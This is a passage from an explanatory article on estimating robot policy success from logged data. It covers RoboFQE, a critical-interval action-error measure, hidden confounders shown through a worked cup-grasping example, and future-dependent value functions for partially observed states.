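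Deng and colleagues therefore recommend RoboFQE for policies whose behaviour is close to that in the log, such as successive versions from one training run. The real-arm test favoured the method because all three policies had trained on the log's demonstrations. The researchers also didn't establish whether RoboFQE works for tasks that are missing from the log, where a large video model might do better. But RoboFQE can evaluate policies that take the robot's joint angles as input, which a model that generates only images can't do. Its errors for such policies ranged from 6.4% to 21.9%.

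### Action error at the moments that matter

An engineer who has only demonstrations can check how far a policy's proposed actions differ from the expert's. This is easy to do, but it predicted real success poorly in the SIMPLER study. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng et al., June 2026) traced much of the problem to measuring the error over the whole demonstration. A gripper can carry a bottle across a table along many equally good paths, but it must line up closely with the bottle to grasp it.

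Suppose policy A has a typical squared error of 0.04 while carrying and 0.01 while grasping, and policy B has 0.01 while carrying and 0.03 while grasping. Carrying takes up most of the steps, so B has the lower overall error, even though A is better at grasping, which decides the outcome.

Huang and colleagues use a vision-language model to mark the stretches of each demonstration that involve purposeful contact, precise positioning or visibly difficult handling, and measure the error only there. They also average overlapping predictions, as the robot's own software does, and allow for small differences in timing, so a gripper that closes one step early adds little to the error.

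Across 27 policies in simulation, the new measure had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary error. The ideal is −1, because a lower error should mean a higher success rate. An engineer who chose the policy with the lowest ordinary error would have got one with a success rate 42.5 percentage points below the best, while choosing by the new measure would have given the best policy. The marked stretches alone brought the correlation to −0.78, which is most of the improvement. Among five policies trained on different amounts of data, ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90 with success, meaning that policies with higher error tended to succeed more often.

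The results on real robots are weaker evidence because each comparison involved only four policies, which a random ranking would put in the right order one time in 24. When the same people collected the training and test demonstrations, the measure ranked the policies perfectly in three of four comparisons. When different people collected the two sets, the correlations ranged from −1.00 to +0.40.

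This method assumes that the expert acted well and measures how closely the policy agrees with the expert. It doesn't use the policy's outcomes or anyone's failures, so a good grasp that no demonstrator used would count as an error. The engineer learns which policy is probably better, but not how often it would succeed. Huang and colleagues consider the measure less suitable for long tasks that require planning or memory.

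### Coverage and hidden causes

Estimates from logged outcomes depend on two assumptions that the log can't fully confirm. One is coverage, meaning that the log contains the actions the target policy would take, in the situations where it would take them. Suppose the target policy uses a third grip that isn't in the log on 30% of attempts, and succeeds on 87% of the remaining attempts. Its overall success rate could be anything from 61% to 91%, and logging more attempts with the other two grips wouldn't narrow that range.

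An engineer can count grips, so she would notice this gap. Counting situations is much harder when each is a camera image, and impossible when the sensors can't tell two situations apart. If they can't tell a full cup from an empty one, for example, the log might contain no full cups and she couldn't see that from the data.

The other assumption is that nothing outside the log influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Statisticians call such a cause a confounder. Suppose a human operator standing beside the table controls the arm. Half the cups are full, and she can see which ones from above, but the robot's camera films from the side. The rim grip is riskier with a full cup, so she mostly uses it for empty ones.

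| | Empty cups | Full cups | All cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the body grip | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Success with the rim grip | 85% | 35% | 60% |
| How often the operator chooses the body grip | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The body grip is better for both full and empty cups. But in 1,000 logged attempts, the robot used the body grip mostly on full cups (450 of 500) and the rim grip mostly on empty ones (450 of 500). As a result, the body grip succeeded in 385 of 500 attempts (77%) and the rim grip in 400 of 500 (80%). An engineer who has only the log would conclude that the rim grip is slightly better.

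Importance sampling doesn't help. The operator's choice can't be predicted from the camera images, so the recorded probability of each grip is 50%, and the weights seem correct. The estimate for a policy that always uses the body grip is 77%, but the true rate is 85%. For a policy that always uses the rim, the estimate is 80% and the true rate is 60%. Doubly robust estimation and fitted Q-evaluation are biased in the same way, and a larger log would make the estimates more precise without removing the bias.

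No analysis of this log could expose the error, because the log would look identical if every cup weighed the same and the two grips really succeeded 77% and 80% of the time. If the engineer weighs the cups, she can compare the grips separately for full and empty ones and recover the 85% and 60%. She could also have a coin toss choose the grip for some attempts, so that the choice doesn't depend on what the operator sees.

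The robot's own condition can also be a hidden cause. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) notes that a drop in battery voltage can weaken a motor's response to the same command. If an operator switches to gentle movements whenever she hears a motor straining, gentle movements will look less effective than they are.

Logs produced by a policy are safer in this respect. A policy can respond only to its inputs, so if engineers record all of them, anything outside the log can affect its choices only through those recorded inputs. Gürtler and colleagues collected their logs by running trained policies on real robots.

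### When the log does not show the full state

Partial observability is still a problem in such logs. If an image doesn't show whether a cup is full, fitted Q-evaluation has to give full and empty cups the same value. The engineer could also give the network every earlier observation and action, which may contain clues. But then the log has to cover whole histories, and Zhang and Jiang show that the ratio involved is the same product of weights that makes importance sampling fail.

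*Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) offers a way around this by using the observations that follow soon afterwards as clues to the hidden state. Gao and colleagues give an everyday reason why this can work: a small push can reveal how an object responds to force.

Suppose the arm sags slightly after lifting 80% of full cups and 10% of empty ones, and the target policy succeeds with 75% of full cups and 95% of empty ones. The engineer looks for two numbers, g(sag) and g(no sag), that average to the right value for each kind of cup:

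0.8 g(sag) + 0.2 g(no sag) = 0.75

0.1 g(sag) + 0.9 g(no sag) = 0.95

The solution g is about 0.69 when the arm sags and 0.98 when it doesn't. If half the cups are full, the arm sags on 45% of lifts, and the average of g over the log is 85%. This average equals the policy's true success rate, and she can calculate it without knowing which cups were full.

In practice she wouldn't know the numbers in these equations either. Uehara and colleagues learn g, which they call a future-dependent value function, from an equation that links each step to the next and has to hold on average after every short history. The equation uses the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for one step at a time, so it avoids the product over the whole attempt. The method recovers the target policy's value under three conditions:

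- Observability: the next few observations contain enough information about the hidden state. If full and empty cups made the arm sag equally often, the two equations above would have no solution.
- Invertibility: the last few observations and actions also contain enough information about it. Otherwise, an error for full cups could cancel an error for empty ones, and the wrong g would pass the test.
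- Overlap: the behaviour policy reaches the hidden states, and takes the actions, that the target policy would.

The method also requires a target policy with a short memory and a behaviour policy that acted on recorded observations. It therefore can't be used on the log of the operator who looked into the cups. Other researchers have developed methods for confounded logs, but according to Uehara and colleagues, these require the operator's choices to depend only on the hidden state. Uehara and colleagues tested their own method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with noise added to the readings. It was more accurate than importance sampling and than a similar method that treated the noisy readings as the full state.

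Even when all three conditions hold, the estimate can be too imprecise to use. If the arm sagged with 50% of full cups and 45% of empty ones, the equations would still have a solution, but g would be −1.25 for a sag and 2.75 for no sag. A small error in the observed share of sags would then cause an error four times as large in the estimated success rate. Zhang and Jiang show that the bounds on such values can grow exponentially with the length of the task. They prove that stronger conditions prevent this. One requires the behaviour policy to overlap with the target policy both up to each step and from that step onwards. These conditions concern hidden states, so an engineer can't confirm them from the log alone.
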